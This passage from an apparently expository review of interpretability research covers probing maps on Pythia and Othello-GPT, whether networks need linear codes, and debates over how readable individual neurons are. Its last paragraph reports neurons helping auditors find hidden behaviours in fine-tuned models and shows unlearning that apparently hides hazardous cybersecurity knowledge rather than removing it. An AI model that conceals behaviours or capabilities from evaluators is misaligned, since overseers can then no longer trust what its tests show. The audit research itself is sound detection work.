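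The maps didn't match the network to every algorithm. One that stores the first of the four inputs scored about 50% with every kind of map. Further experiments suggested that the network retains that input but that the non-linear map was too small to extract it.

The other experiment used Pythia language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses one variable, whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA, to choose the answer. Non-linear maps matched this algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size. They could also match it to the two smallest models after full training, even though those models never learn the task. The theorem doesn't cover these results, because it assumes that the network can do the task.

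The researchers repeated the test throughout the training of the largest model, which has 410 million weights. The model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps, but an eight-layer map gave a nearly perfect match at every stage. Maps with one or two layers succeeded only later in training, and linear maps came close only once the model was fully trained.

Researchers who use only linear maps can therefore miss a real code, but if they allow maps of any complexity, they can seem to find one that isn't there. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex the maps should be without assuming something about how networks encode information.

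### Ways out of the dilemma

One response is to allow only non-linear maps that express a specific hypothesis. The onion code for sequences, for example, has just one vector for each token and one scale for each position, which leaves the map little capacity to perform the network's computation itself. But onion edits also worked on large networks that don't use an onion code, so even a narrow hypothesis needs to be compared with simpler alternatives.

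Testing the map on new data also helps. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that researchers can learn it from limited data or that it will work on unseen inputs. Geiger and colleagues connect this to an old problem in philosophy. Early theories held that a physical system implements a computation if one can map its states to the computation's states while preserving the transitions. Critics argued that this would make almost any system implement almost any computation. Geiger and colleagues think generalisation and prediction offer the best way to approach the question of which maps to allow.

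However, the new data have to differ enough from the data used to fit the map. Sutter and colleagues measured their matches on held-out examples, and untrained models still reached 100%. The maps had evidently learned the task well enough to handle more sentences of the same kind. A harder test would be to fit the map on one set of names and sentence patterns and apply it to others, or to fit it on one task and use it in another. A map that has found a variable the network uses for several tasks should keep working when the task changes, while a map that is only doing the task itself will probably fail.

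Untrained networks provide another check, as they do for ordinary probes. If the same kind of map perfectly matches both the trained 410-million-weight model and its untrained copy, the match does not show what the model learned. The simplest map that works is more informative, because it became simpler as training progressed. Researchers could report scores for maps of increasing complexity on both trained and untrained networks. If a fairly simple map works only on the trained network, training has probably made the variable easier to extract.

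This comparison can also mislead, because a lower score after training doesn't always mean that the network holds less information. The two smallest Pythia models matched the algorithm less well after training than before. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late in training, these models' activations became concentrated in a few directions, which made the rest of the information harder for the map to extract.

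None of these checks measures how often a test misses knowledge that a network holds. To measure that, researchers need networks in which they already know what knowledge is stored and in what form. They could train networks that use linear, curved and onion codes, give the networks to a team that doesn't know which is which, and count how many codes each method finds.

### Does the network itself need linear codes?

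There is a good argument that linear methods miss little of the knowledge a network holds. Elhage and colleagues made it in 2022, in a passage that Garg and colleagues quote. Neurons and attention heads both start by taking weighted sums of their input activations, so they can respond directly to a concept that such a sum can pick out. If the concept has a non-linear form, the network needs more than one step to use it. We would therefore expect a network to put information into linear form before using it, and a linear probe at the right layer should then be able to read it.

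This argument limits what a single component can do, but several components can do more. Othello-GPT's activations contain whether the disc on a square belongs to the current player or the opponent, and whose turn it is. If the network needed the disc's colour, two neurons could compute it from these, and the weights that combine their outputs could use it to change the score of some move directly. The network would then have used the colour even though no linear probe could read it from the residual stream.

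Attention is another exception, because an attention score multiplies a weighted sum from one position by a weighted sum from another, so it can depend on how two activations relate. Claude 3.5 Haiku compares its character count with the line width this way. A network can also convert a non-linear code one piece at a time, as networks with an onion code do.

The result on interference weakens the argument further. Garg and colleagues showed that adding an offset and an activation function to a linear probe, which makes it much like a neuron, does not greatly increase the number of concepts a layer can hold. So if a linear probe can't read a concept because of interference, a single neuron probably can't either. But many neurons might each pick up a noisy version of the concept, and later layers could combine these versions.

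It seems that a network can't use knowledge unless some weighted sums depend on it. But those sums need not correspond to any concept a researcher would think to test. One way to find them is to study the sums that the network's own neurons compute.

### Are individual neurons readable?

For years, most researchers thought this was hopeless because many neurons respond to seemingly unrelated things. The standard explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in overlapping directions. Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers, himself included, had misread the evidence.

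A well-known neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, responds to both cats and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both. When Cammarata retrained a version of InceptionV1 with a better architecture but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

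Estimates of how many neurons can be interpreted have also risen for language models, and the models themselves may have changed. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. Counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates that in the newer model Qwen3-32B about 90% have one main function, 7% have two related functions and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Many functions that appear unrelated seem to result from how a neuron developed during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

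Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation one considers. Results depend heavily on the standard used. In Othello-GPT, where the rules are fully known, decision trees described fewer than half the neurons in one layer well. The trees had to predict each neuron's activation in detail, which is much more demanding than naming its main job.

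Critics responded quickly, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic idea of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a major change to the overall outlook. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far, and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

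Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% can both be reasonable because they measure different things. A researcher could know what every part of a network responds to without knowing how the network solves a problem.

### What a neuron-by-neuron search could miss

In November, Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others published more detailed evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many small MLPs, called experts. For each token, they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the chosen experts. This raised the model's loss, the average of $-\log p(\text{correct token})$, by only 2.9%. So only a few strongly active neurons seem to matter for each token, and short descriptions fit strong activations best.

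An average can hide rare but important failures, though. Suppose the average loss is normally 2, and switching off weak activations affects only one token in 100, raising the loss on that token by 5.8. The average rises by 0.058, or 2.9%, but the probability of the correct answer on the affected token falls by a factor of about 330. The model could therefore lose knowledge it seldom uses with little change in the average. Testing it on rare facts with the weak activations switched off would show whether this happens.

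The descriptions did well in tests. A model that read a neuron's description could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, but the comparison passages were random text. A passage about Colorado is much easier to distinguish from random text than from a passage about Utah. In a more demanding test, the researchers replaced strong activations with values simulated from the description. This repaired 73% as much of the damage from removing the neuron as the best possible replacement of this kind could.

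The sparsity result may also look less impressive in other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Within a family, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Nobody could explain a prediction by reading 286,000 neuron descriptions, even if every description were clear.

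Describing what a neuron responds to may also be the wrong approach. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked instead at what each neuron adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. These prompts have little else in common, and an automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention the name. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

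These findings concern MLP neurons, and the residual stream may be harder to read. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that well-trained transformers near full capacity compress many features into the residual stream but not into their neurons, because the residual stream needs compression more and overlapping features everywhere would create too much interference. If so, neurons are a good place to see what a network reads and writes, but searching them one by one could still miss information that only attention moves and uses.

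In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap tested how useful neurons are in practice. Neurons chosen without labelled examples generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than trained classifiers. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received further training. Shone and Dunlap then examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the training methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, so anyone who tested only the models' answers could have concluded that it was gone. The neurons helped show how the knowledge was hidden.
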